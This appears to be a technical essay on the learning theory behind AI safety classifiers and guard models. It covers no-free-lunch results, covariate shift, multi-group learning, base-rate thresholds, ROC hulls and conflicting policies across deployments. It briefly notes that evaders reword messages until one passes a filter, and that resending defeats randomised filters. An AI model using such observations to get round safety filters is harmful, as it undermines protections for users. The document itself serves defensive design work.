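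Lattimore and Hutter give more weight to labellings that short programs can produce, and prove that some algorithm then has an average error below one half. The proof uses the simplest labelling, in which every input has the same label. Its weight stays above a fixed level however many inputs there are, so an algorithm can do slightly better than chance by guessing "harmful" for the unlabelled inputs whenever every labelled input is harmful. In all other cases it can do at least as well as chance. They call this result "extremely weak". It shows only that the error is below one half when all but a fixed number of inputs are already labelled.

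Wolpert is unimpressed for a different reason. He says this work simply assumes a particular distribution and then finds that some algorithms suit it better than others, as one would expect from his theorems.

Ebtekar and colleagues also point out that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and that a suitable language can make almost anything look simple. They propose favouring rules that are accessible, meaning that a short program can produce them using all the information its user already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command can fetch it from the internet. Similarly, "ask this language model whether the prompt breaks the policy" is a short instruction for a company that has a language model, though it would be enormous if the company had to write out everything the model has learned. This is probably the best explanation of why a moderator, or a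 classifier built on a language model, would treat the two unseen prompts about weapons as suspicious. The moderator and the classifier both start with a lot of information that the six labels don't contain.

Their main result is about predicting a sequence of binary outcomes, such as labels, one at a time. It builds on a standard fact about mixtures of predictors. Let predictor $i$ give the whole sequence $x$ a probability of $\nu_i(x)$, and let the mixture $\xi$ be the average of all the predictors with weights $w_i$. Since $\xi(x) \ge w_i \nu_i(x)$,

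$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{\nu_i(x)} + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss in bits, where a coin-flip guess loses one bit per label. If a predictor has a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture loses at most 10 bits more than that predictor, even over a million labels. Ebtekar and colleagues take a mixture of all programs, with more weight on short ones, and give it access to everything its user knows. They prove that another predictor can beat this mixture substantially only if that predictor's code already contains information the user lacked about the labels, so nobody can devise such a predictor without having that information.

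This answers Wolpert's demand without assuming which labellings are likely. The mixture might still predict badly, but then no rival the user could realistically have built would have done much better. It has two serious limits as a guide to building filters. No computer can calculate the mixture, because of the halting problem (no program can always tell whether another program will ever finish). The proof also assumes that the predictor learns the correct label after each guess. Lattimore and Hutter note that bounds of this type limit the total number of errors but don't indicate when they happen. A guard model that a company trains once and never updates could make all of its errors after deployment.

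### Evidence that real labels are simple

Whether real labels have short programs is partly an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested this by compression in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023). A trained classifier gives each possible label a probability, and a standard coding method can use these probabilities to store the correct labels in about $-\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$ bits. If that figure plus the size of the compressed classifier is well below the size of the raw labels, the labels have structure.

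Random labels almost never compress. At most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of all labellings can be shortened by $k$ bits or more. Suppose a company has 100,000 labels, half of them harmful, and $q = 0.9$ for each prompt and its nearest predecessor. The copying rule then stores the labels in about 46,900 bits. Adding 10,000 bits for the program still leaves a saving of about 43,100 bits, and fewer than one in $2^{43,000}$ of the possible labellings can be shortened that much.

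Goldblum and colleagues greatly compressed the labels in most of their tabular datasets and in two standard collections of small photographs, so they could reject the hypothesis that those labels were drawn uniformly at random. They also rearranged tabular data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks, into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still did well, although the images had no meaningful spatial layout.

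GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. GPT-2 networks with random weights, which had not been trained on any data, also assigned higher probability to simple, repetitive sequences. If both the world and the networks are biased towards simplicity, the inner product is large, which would explain why the same kind of network works on so many problems.

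The evidence against the uniform average is strong, but it is less direct for harm detection because the labelled datasets were tables and photographs. Harm labels can also be compressible simply because harmful prompts are rare. If 1% of prompts are harmful, 100,000 labels can be compressed to about 8,100 bits using that percentage alone, without any information about which prompts are harmful. A fair test would use equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, as Goldblum and colleagues did with the labels in their tables.

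The networks' preference for simplicity is not universal either. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, 2024) examined untrained networks and found that the preference depends on components such as the activation function, residual connections and layer normalisation, so a different design can have a different bias.

Ebtekar and colleagues object that this is another argument from past experience, and that the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it too. The objection is philosophically correct, but a company that accepts any evidence from experience can reasonably accept this evidence as well.

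Goldblum and colleagues conclude that no-free-lunch theorems should not be used to argue for specialised learning algorithms. Their conclusion makes it more plausible that the company with schoolchildren, security researchers and novelists among its users can use one learning algorithm for all three groups, but it doesn't follow that one trained classifier will work for all of them.

### Scepticism without an average

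Some sceptical results still hold if we reject the uniform average. Belot (2020) uses no average in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*. He considers a method that receives an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and predicts each next digit. The method succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes.

From that point on, the sequence consists of the method's predictions, so a finite opening determines the rest. One could therefore list all the sequences on which the method succeeds by listing all the finite openings, but one could not list all infinite sequences. In this sense, failures vastly outnumber successes. Every method also has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite prediction and succeeds on an entirely different set of sequences.

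Every method has a better one. To prove this, suppose we have a list of sequences the method fails to predict and a second method that can predict them. A new method can switch between the two each time it makes a mistake. It will eventually settle on whichever works, so it succeeds wherever the original did and on the listed sequences too.

These results are hard to dispute, but the standard of success is strict. In a world where $q$ stays at 0.9, the copying rule never stops making mistakes 10% of the time, so it counts as a failure, although many companies would accept that error rate. Belot gets similar results for methods that forecast probabilities, where a steady forecast of 0.9 could count as a success. He also stresses that learning becomes manageable with strong enough assumptions. For example, if the sequence comes from repeated tosses of one biased coin, it is easy to estimate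 the bias. He concludes that choosing a learning method is a bet about what the world is like.

### Bias and unfamiliar traffic

Every safety classifier relies on such a bet. The bet may be built into a measure of similarity, a list of candidates or a pretrained language model, and it can fail on traffic unlike the training data, as it did when Gemini probes trained on short prompts were given long ones. Goldblum and colleagues rightly distinguish this from the problem in the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern problems that a learning algorithm can't learn well even from data on those same problems. A classifier can fail on unfamiliar inputs even when its algorithm would have learned to classify them easily from a few thousand suitable examples.

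Novelists are a plausible case, because the nearest labelled neighbour of a poisoning scene may be a real request for poison, and copying its label would flag the scene. Suppose $q$ is 0.9 for most users but only 0.2 for novelists, who send 5% of the prompts. The copying rule's overall error is then 13.5%, not much above the 10% that the company measured before the novelists arrived, but it gets 80% of the novelists' prompts wrong. The reversed rule would make a quarter as many mistakes on those prompts, although it would get 90% of other users' prompts wrong.

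## One classifier for many user populations under a single policy

The reversed rule beats the copying rule on novelists' prompts, but novelists don't need a separate classifier if a single one can tell which prompts are theirs. That classifier could copy the nearest label for most prompts and reverse it for novelists' prompts, which would lower its overall error from 13.5% to 10.5%.

How well one classifier can serve every group depends on how the groups differ. The easiest case is covariate shift, where the groups send different texts but a given text is equally likely to be harmful whoever sends it. We also assume that the company has one policy and that each kind of mistake is equally bad in every group.

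### The best rule for every mix of texts

Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that text $x$ is harmful, $c_m$ the cost of a miss and $c_a$ the cost of a false alarm. Passing $x$ has an expected cost of $c_m\,\eta(x)$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $c_a(1-\eta(x))$. Flagging is therefore cheaper whenever

$$\eta(x) > t, \qquad t = \frac{c_a}{c_a + c_m}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold $t$ is one half. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, $t$ is 1/11, or about 9%.

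Let $h^*$ be the classifier that follows this rule, and let $h$ be any other classifier. For a population $D$ that sends text $x$ with probability $P_D(x)$, the difference in expected cost per message is

$$C_D(h) - C_D(h^*) = (c_a + c_m)\sum_{x:\,h(x)\neq h^*(x)} P_D(x)\,|\eta(x) - t|.$$

No term in the sum can be negative, so $h^*$ is at least as good as $h$ for every population. It is strictly better for any population that sometimes sends a text on which the two disagree, unless that text is exactly at the threshold. So $h^*$ dominates every classifier that disagrees with it on any text not at the threshold.

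Under a single policy, the labels stay fixed while the mix of texts can be anything, so one classifier is best for everyone. The no-free-lunch theorem reaches the opposite conclusion because it fixes the mix of texts and averages over all possible labels. If schoolchildren, security researchers and novelists differed only in what they wrote, the company would have no reason in principle to give them different filters.

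The proof does require a loss that is defined for each message separately. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, discuss a measure that violates this assumption, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. On that measure, the best threshold for each group is the group's own base rate. The best classifier would flag a text with a 30% chance of harm in a group where 2% of messages are harmful, and pass the same text in a group where 60% are. Developers who tune on a combination of the two rates, as Kramár and colleagues did, can therefore find that groups need different classifiers even when any given text has the same chance of harm in every group.

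### Messages containing "kill"

Suppose the policy is to flag any message suggesting that someone may really be killed, including by suicide. The company collects 1,000 messages containing the word "kill" from players of an online game and 1,000 from people writing to a crisis line. Under the policy, 2% of the gamers' messages and 60% of the crisis line's are harmful. In the table, misses and false alarms count equally.

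| Rule | Errors, gamers | Errors, crisis line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all | 980 | 400 | 1,380 |
| Pass all | 20 | 600 | 620 |
| Pass gamers, flag crisis line | 20 | 400 | 420 |

A classifier that looks only for the word "kill" has to treat all 2,000 messages alike, so it can either pass them all or flag them all. Passing them all is better when the groups send equal numbers of messages, but flagging them all is better once the crisis line sends more than 4.8 times as many as the gamers. A classifier that recognises the group from the surrounding text does at least as well as either option on each group, and therefore on any mix of the two.

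Whether this is covariate shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the single word "kill", it isn't, because the word has a 2% chance of being harmful in one group and a 60% chance in the other. If the input is the whole message, a given message can have the same chance of harm in both groups, which then differ only in the messages they send. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that, in general, dropping parts of the input can mean covariate shift no longer holds. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a real-data example in which a model that predicts employment in West Virginia is then used in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so if education is left out, people with the same inputs have different chances of having a job in the two states.

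Sometimes the information missing from a classifier's input is earlier in the conversation. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a user of an AI mental-health service who had set up a private code of shapes and colours, in which red meant "about to do it". When the user later sent only the symbols, the safety classifier did not trigger, but the chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources. In *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, Yang and Grenon-Godbout (2023) found that their model, which uses the chat history as well as the current line, consistently outperformed conventional toxicity models on three multiplayer games.

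The classifier has to recognise the group fairly reliably for this to help much. If it got the group wrong for a random 10% of messages, it would make 116 errors on the gamers, nearly six times as many as a filter that passed everything. Its total would be 536, still the lowest of the single-classifier options, but it would no longer dominate. A classifier that also told individual messages apart could make fewer than the 420 errors that remain with perfect group recognition, by finding some of the 20 real threats among the gamers and some of the 400 harmless messages on the crisis line.

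### Why trained classifiers fall short

Nobody knows $\eta(x)$, and developers have to estimate it from examples, so a specialised filter can beat a general one even where a single ideal rule exists. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports Verily's test of its own filter for mental-health crises, which made 16 errors on 1,800 messages and outperformed general guardrails from OpenAI and NVIDIA. This is good evidence that those general filters were not $h^*$, but it isn't evidence against the possibility that a single filter could match Verily's on crisis messages and do well elsewhere.

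Part of the shortfall comes from a limited model class. For example, a classifier that adds up a score for each word gives "kill" the same score in a game and in a confession. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that such a model may fit well only in some regions of the input. The regions it should fit depend on the traffic, so the best model in the class can differ between populations.

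Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove how much the model class matters. If it contains the true $\eta$, then ordinary training on the old traffic is as good for the new traffic as any method can be, up to a constant factor. With $n$ examples, the excess loss is roughly at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n},$$

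where $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measure how much a typical text from the old and new traffic reveals about each of the model's parameters. When the two mixes are the same, the numerator is just the number of parameters. It grows if the new traffic depends on parameters about which the old traffic said little. If the class doesn't contain the true $\eta$, ordinary training loses this guarantee, and in some cases the best method gives more weight to training examples that are common in the new traffic. Weighting of that kind produces a different classifier for each population.

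Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to represent the true relationship between inputs and labels, at least approximately. That is plausible for guard models built on language models, but the bound is not very informative for them, because they usually have far more parameters than there are labelled training examples.

Rare groups are a separate problem because they barely affect the overall error that training reduces. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on several English dialects, and one text filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than those in standard English. A similar number of typos did not have this effect, so the cause was something about the dialect beyond odd spelling. Bad labels may also contribute. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which reviews earlier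 studies, reports that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Collecting more labels from the same people would not fix this bias.

However, a gap in error rates between groups can overstate how differently a classifier treats them, because the texts being compared may differ too. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, against at most 3.6% for any other group. When the comparison used the same sentences for every group, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 false alarms were reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. Much of the gap in false alarms therefore came from the mix of texts, although differences in miss rates mostly remained when the sentences were the same. Even $h^*$ can have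 very unequal error rates, since some groups send more ambiguous texts than others. For example, the best of the three rules for "kill" is wrong about 2% of the gamers' messages and 40% of the crisis line's.

Finally, some texts are unlike anything in the training data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that where new inputs don't overlap with the training inputs, the training data don't determine the correct labels, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. People trying to evade a filter make all these weaknesses matter more, because they reword their messages until one gets through, which shifts traffic towards the classifier's errors.

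### Coming close to the best rule for every group

Multi-group learning is the branch of learning theory that asks how well one trained predictor can do on many groups at once. Rothblum and Yona formalised it. Take a list of groups $\mathcal{G}$, which may overlap, and a benchmark class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate classifiers. With high probability, the trained predictor $f$ must satisfy

$$L(f \mid g) \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} L(h \mid g) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every group } g \in \mathcal{G},$$

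where $L(f \mid g)$ is its average loss on messages from group $g$. The best candidate can be different for each group, so $f$ has to compete with a whole team of specialists.

This is why $f$ may have to lie outside the benchmark class. If the class contains only "flag all" and "pass all", the best candidate is "pass all" for the gamers and "flag all" for the crisis line, so no rule in the class matches the best candidate for both groups.

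Overlapping groups are harder, because their specialists can classify the same message differently. Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, give an example that applies here with the labels changed. Suppose a third of messages mention only distress, a third mention only a game and a third mention both, with chances of harm of 1/2, 0 and 2/3. The average chance of harm is 7/12 for messages that mention distress, so the best constant rule for that group's specialist is to flag. The average is 1/3 for messages that mention a game, so the best constant rule for that specialist is to pass. A predictor that flags every message mentioning distress and passes the rest does at least as well as each specialist on its own group. Its error on distress messages is 5/12, the same as the distress specialist's, and its error on game messages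 is 1/6, half the game specialist's 1/3.

An obvious method is to split the messages into cells, one for each combination of group memberships, and train a classifier on each. But ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 cells, many of them nearly empty. In the worst case, this method's error grows with the square root of the number of groups, while the error of better methods grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. For 1,000 groups, those factors are about 32 and 2.6.

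Rothblum and Yona showed that the logarithm is achievable for groups above a chosen minimum share of the data. They also showed that, under mild conditions, the losses that allow the guarantee are those that one can minimise text by text, as in the proof for $h^*$. However, Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, calculate that the amount of data Rothblum and Yona's algorithm needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$. They reduce this to $1/\varepsilon^2$. For a margin of 5 percentage points, these factors are about 26 billion and 400.

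Tosh and Hsu's bound on the excess error is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{H}||\mathcal{G}|)}{n_g}},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$. With 1,000 candidates and 100 groups, and leaving out the constants, this is 0.034 for a group with 10,000 examples and 0.34 for a group with 100. Doubling the number of groups hardly changes either figure, but halving the margin for one group takes four times as many examples from that group. If schoolchildren send 2% of the messages, a random sample has to be 50 times as large as the number of schoolchildren's messages it needs to contain.

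A group needs less data when its texts are clear-cut. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the excess error falls as $1/n_g$ if some candidate makes the best decision on every text in the group and $\eta(x)$ stays at least a fixed distance from one half. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that without such conditions the $1/\varepsilon^2$ data requirement can't be improved in general, even with unlimited computing power.

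The method behind Tosh and Hsu's bound treats each pair of a candidate classifier and a group as an expert that is active only for messages from that group. It goes through the training messages one at a time and shifts weight towards experts that did well while active. The result is a randomised predictor, which could block a message once and pass the same message later. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) shows, for a related problem, how to turn a randomised predictor into a fixed classifier when the probability of each label for a given text is the same in every population.

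Tosh and Hsu's simpler algorithm, Prepend, builds a list of instructions. It starts with the best single candidate for all the data, then looks for a group on which another candidate does better by more than a set margin. If it finds one, it puts "for this group, use this candidate" at the front of the list and searches again. With the novelists, it would put the reversed rule in front of the copying rule. Each addition lowers the overall training error by at least the group's share of the data times the margin, so the algorithm eventually stops. If each group has at least 5% of the data and the margin is 10 percentage points, a list that starts with an error of 13.5% can have at most 27 additions. The drawback of this simpler method is that it needs about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples.

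*Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (Deng and Hsu, 2024) presents an algorithm that avoids the trade-off when the groups are nested, such as all users, then gamers, then teenage gamers. The algorithm starts with the largest group and works down, giving a subgroup its own classifier only if that classifier clearly beats the one inherited from the group above. The required margin is larger for subgroups with fewer examples, which stops the algorithm from choosing a classifier based on only a few messages. On twelve US census datasets, it matched or beat Prepend on almost every group. Its advantage over ordinary training shrank as the candidate classifiers became more flexible, so a company that already uses a large guard model might gain less from it.

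### Listing and recognising the groups

All of these guarantees require someone to list the groups in advance, so they don't cover novelists if the company never thought to list them. Rothblum and Yona add that if the benchmark class contains no good classifier for a group, $f$ can satisfy the guarantee and still serve that group badly. The guarantee also doesn't cover a new population with unfamiliar texts, because every listed group is part of the traffic that supplied the training data.

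Tax, Haimovich and colleagues report in *MCGrad* (2025) that practitioners at Meta often struggled to specify groups. Their algorithm needs only the features that define groups, such as age and country, and automatically finds where a model's scores are off. It aims to calibrate scores within each group, so that about 80% of the items scored 0.8 in each group are positive. This guarantee differs from that of multi-group learning, but it helps when one threshold has to apply to everyone. In live tests on 27 models at Meta, the version with MCGrad beat the existing one on 24.

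The classifier's input must also contain enough information to identify which groups a message belongs to. A company can add account information, such as an estimate of the user's age, but privacy rules may prevent this, and few accounts record whether the user is a novelist. Sometimes the text is enough, as when a poisoning scene includes characters and dialogue. But if a novelist and a poisoner send identical requests, a classifier that reads only the text must give both the same answer.

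## Differences in base rates, error costs and policies

In the previous section, $h^*$ was the best classifier under the strong assumptions that a given text was equally likely to be harmful whoever sent it, and that every group had the same policy and error costs. Real deployments often differ in these respects. One product may attract more attackers than another, a missed harmful message may do more damage in a school than in a security company, and a children's edition may have its own rules. The right decision about the same text can therefore differ between deployments. When it does, a classifier that receives only the text can't be right in all of them.

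### The threshold formula

In the previous section, flagging a text was worthwhile if its chance of harm, $\eta(x)$, was above $c_a/(c_a+c_m)$. Put another way, the odds of harm have to be above $c_a/c_m$, the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Bayes' rule splits those odds into two factors:

$$\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

As before, $\pi$ is the base rate, $p_1(x)$ is the probability of the text among harmful messages and $p_0(x)$ is its probability among harmless ones. Moving the base rate to the other side gives the rule. Flag the text when

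$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c_a}{c_m}.$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the text is among harmful messages than among harmless ones. The right side depends only on the deployment. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University derive the same kind of rule and treat the likelihood ratio as the strength of the evidence. When harm is rare, a flag requires stronger evidence.

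Suppose a text is ten times as common among harmful messages as among harmless ones, and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. If 10% of the traffic is harmful, the threshold for that ratio is 0.09, so the company should flag the text, which has a 53% chance of being harmful. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, the threshold is about 100, so the company should pass the same text, which has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Any rule that treats the text the same way in both deployments makes the wrong choice in one of them.

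Different error costs have the same effect even when the base rate is the same. A school that considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms should flag every text with more than about a 1% chance of harm. A security company that considers a miss as bad as two false alarms should flag only texts with more than about a 33% chance, so only the school should flag a text with a 5% chance of harm.

A fixed rule can still be best in some cases. If the same text is never harmful in one message and harmless in another, every likelihood ratio is zero or infinite and the threshold makes no difference. A fixed rule can also be best if the company has a different goal, such as catching as much harm as possible while flagging at most 1% of harmless messages. The Carnegie Mellon notes show that the best rule is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio, but this threshold doesn't depend on the base rate,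 because neither the miss rate nor the false alarm rate does. The company could then keep one threshold while the base rate changes, though the resulting errors may do a lot of damage.

### Costs per million messages

A hypothetical classifier has two settings, and a miss again counts as much as 100 false alarms. Setting A catches 95% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. Setting B catches 70% of harmful messages but flags only 0.01% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for a million messages, with error costs measured in false alarms.

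| Base rate | Setting | Misses | False alarms | Total cost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | 5,000 | 9,000 | 509,000 | 91% |
| 10% | B | 30,000 | 90 | about 3,000,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | A | 5 | about 10,000 | about 10,500 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | B | 30 | about 100 | about 3,100 | 41% |

Setting A's errors cost about a sixth as much as setting B's at the high base rate, but more than three times as much at the low one. The costs are equal when about one message in 2,500 is harmful.

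Precision, the share of flags that are right, is a poor guide for choosing between A and B. B has higher precision at both base rates, even though its error cost is six times A's at one of them. But precision matters to the people who review the flags. With A at the low base rate, a reviewer would read about 106 flagged messages for each harmful one.

The ranking at the low base rate depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, which is hard to estimate. If a miss is more than about 400 times as bad, A is the better setting there too. The ranking at the 10% base rate is much more robust, because B would be better only if a miss were less than about a third as bad as a false alarm.

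### Adjusting a score for a new base rate

The company doesn't need to retrain its classifier each time the base rate changes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how to convert a probability that is correct at one base rate, $b$, into the correct probability at another, $b'$. His formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

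Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages gives a message a score of 0.9. If one in 1,000 messages in the real traffic is harmful, the correct probability that this message is harmful is about 0.9%. A company that considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms should block a message only if that probability is above about 1%, so it should let this one through.

The conversion works only for label shift, where harmful and harmless messages each look the same as before. If the base rate rises because a new kind of attacker has arrived, the conversion can't correct for the unfamiliar messages.

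Elkan also advises against rebalancing the training data to get the desired threshold. He argues that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce, and that it is better to train on the data as they are and apply the costs afterwards. His argument doesn't cover fine-tuned language models, and the Qwen3Guard experiments suggest that the balance does affect those.

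### The ROC convex hull

A company may have several classifiers, each with many possible thresholds, and need to decide which settings to keep. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett solve this problem with a geometric method called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) convex hull.

The first step is to plot each setting as a point, with its false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of harm it catches on the vertical axis. A setting that passes everything is at the bottom left, one that flags everything is at the top right, and a perfect classifier would be at the top left.

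The second step adds the costs. With a miss rate of $m$ and a false alarm rate of $a$, a setting's expected cost per message is $\pi c_m m + (1-\pi)c_a a$. Since this is linear in the two rates, all points with the same cost lie on a straight line with slope

$$s = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c_a}{c_m}.$$

This slope equals the threshold on the likelihood ratio. Lines closer to the top left have lower costs, so the lowest-cost setting is the first point that a line with this slope touches as it moves in from the top left.

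The third step finds the settings that such a line could touch. A string stretched tightly over all the points, from the bottom left corner to the top right, would trace the convex hull. A setting whose point lies below the hull can't have the lowest cost at any base rate or cost ratio, so the company can discard it.

Suppose the company adds a third setting, C, that catches 80% of harm with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. C is a compromise that catches more than B and has fewer false alarms than A, but it lies below the straight line from B to A, which is at 82.4% where the false alarm rate is 0.5%. Even at the base rate where A and B cost the same, which should suit a compromise best, C costs about 12,900 per million messages, compared with about 12,000 for either A or B.

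The last step is to read off the best setting for each range of conditions. With a miss costing 100 false alarms, the hull gives these results:

| Base rate | Cheapest setting |
|---|---|
| Below about 1 in 700,000 | Pass everything |
| From there to about 1 in 2,500 | B |
| From there to about 16.5% | A |
| Above about 16.5% | Flag everything |

In the last row, flagging everything costs less than using A. When 20% of messages are harmful, A misses 10,000 of them per million messages, which costs 1,000,000 before any false alarms, while flagging everything costs 800,000. A company that finds this absurd probably doesn't think a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

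Provost and Fawcett build a hybrid classifier that stores the settings at the corners of the hull and switches between them as conditions change. They prove that, whatever the base rate and error costs, no available setting has a lower cost than the one the hybrid uses. This holds because every available setting lies on or below the hull, and a linear cost is always lowest at a corner.

This is consistent with the argument against fixed rules, because the hybrid takes a second input, a number that represents the current conditions, so it can flag a message in one deployment and pass the same message in another. The company can leave the base rate and costs unspecified while it trains and compares classifiers, but it has to supply them when it runs the hybrid. The company might estimate the base rate from live traffic, or move to a setting with fewer flags when there are too many false alarms.

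The hybrid can beat all of its components if the company limits false alarms. Suppose the filter is allowed to flag at most 0.5% of harmless messages. A exceeds that limit, while B and C meet it and catch 70% and 80% of harm. A hybrid that tosses a weighted coin for each message, using A about 49% of the time and B otherwise, meets the limit and catches 82.4%. However, someone whose message is blocked can send it again and hope for a different result.

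The hull is needed when no single classifier is best at every threshold. This was true of all six medical datasets in earlier results that Provost and Fawcett looked at, and of nine of the ten datasets in their own study with Ron Kohavi. None of these datasets involved content moderation, but the results are fairly good evidence that the best classifier often depends on the base rate and costs.

The method requires accurate estimates of both error rates, and those rates must stay the same in the new deployment. That is plausible if only the base rate changes, but not if the mix of harmless messages changes too. The basic version also treats every miss as equally bad. In moderation, missing a request for nerve agent instructions is presumably far worse than missing an insult, so a company would want separate thresholds for different categories of harm.

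### Policies that disagree

A change of threshold isn't enough when the policies differ. Suppose a children's edition and an adult edition of a chatbot receive exactly the same texts, but their policies give different labels to a share $d$ of the traffic. On each disputed text, any fixed classifier is right under one policy and wrong under the other. Its two error rates therefore satisfy

$$R_1(h) + R_2(h) \ge d.$$

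The two error rates sum to $d$ if the classifier makes no errors on the texts where the policies agree. Each error on those texts adds to both rates. So at least one of the rates must be $d/2$ or more, however good the classifier is and however much data its developers have.

The overall error can understate the problem. Suppose 2% of messages break the adult policy, and those messages plus another 6% break the children's policy, so $d$ is 6%. A classifier that follows the adult policy perfectly has an error rate of 6% in the children's edition, but misses three quarters of the messages the children's policy forbids. A classifier that follows the children's policy perfectly flags about 6% of the messages adults are allowed to send.

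If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the best fixed classifier applies the children's rules to everyone. A stack that combines an adult filter with a children's filter and blocks whatever either one flags gives the same result. The bound applies to any stack whose decisions don't depend on which edition it is serving.

The bound is weaker when the two deployments receive different texts. Each disputed text then adds only the smaller of its probabilities in the two deployments to the minimum sum of the error rates. If no disputed text ever appears in both deployments, the minimum is zero and one classifier can be perfect in both.

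### The joint-error term in domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the study of how to train a classifier in one setting, the source, and use it in another, the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound on the target error that contains a more general version of the same obstacle. Leaving out the terms for sampling error, it is

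$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{g \in \mathcal{H}}\,[R_S(g) + R_T(g)].$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of candidate classifiers. The quantity $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta$ is the largest difference between source and target in how often two candidates disagree. The joint-error term, $\lambda$, is the smallest combined error any single candidate can achieve.

To prove the bound, let $g$ be the candidate with the smallest combined error. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $g$ plus the share of target texts on which $h$ and $g$ disagree. That share is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta$ higher than the corresponding share in the source, and the source share is at most $R_S(h) + R_S(g)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

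If both deployments receive the same texts, $\Delta$ is zero, and the disagreement bound implies that $\lambda \ge d$. If some candidate follows one of the policies perfectly, $\lambda$ is exactly $d$. A large $\lambda$ can come from disagreement between the policies, from a set of candidates that is too limited, or both.

Ben-David and colleagues expected differences in labels to be small in practice. For example, they describe adapting a spam filter to a new user, assuming that people mostly agree about what spam is. That assumption is reasonable for spam, but the policies for a children's edition and an adult edition differ on purpose. A company can't detect this difference from unlabelled messages alone, because it can use them to estimate $\Delta$ but needs labels from the target to estimate $\lambda$.

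Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* how developers can create the problem themselves. In their example, each input is a number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are labelled positive if they are above −1/2. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are labelled positive if they are below 3/2. A classifier that labels everything between −1/2 and 3/2 as positive classifies all source and target inputs correctly.

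Suppose a developer wants the two sets of inputs to look alike, a common aim in domain adaptation. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input puts both sets between 0 and 1. But the positive inputs are now above 1/2 in the source and below 1/2 in the target, so every input has opposite labels in the two settings. Any classifier's error rates in the two settings then add up to 1. A company with several editions therefore has reason to be careful about removing signs of the user's age or the product from a classifier's input.

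### Classifiers that read the policy

The disagreement bound applies to classifiers that receive only the text. If the input also includes the written policy, a knife fight scene with the children's policy and the same scene with the adult policy are different inputs, and one classifier can label both correctly. This turns concept shift into covariate shift. Provided that the written policy settles the label, each combination of text and policy has the same correct label in every deployment. Deployments then differ only in which combinations they contain, so a single best classifier is possible again.

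With only two editions, it may be simpler to train a classifier for each and choose between them by account type. A classifier that takes the written policy as input is more useful when there are many policies or they change often. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model that labels content under a written policy, points out that one platform may promote content that another forbids.

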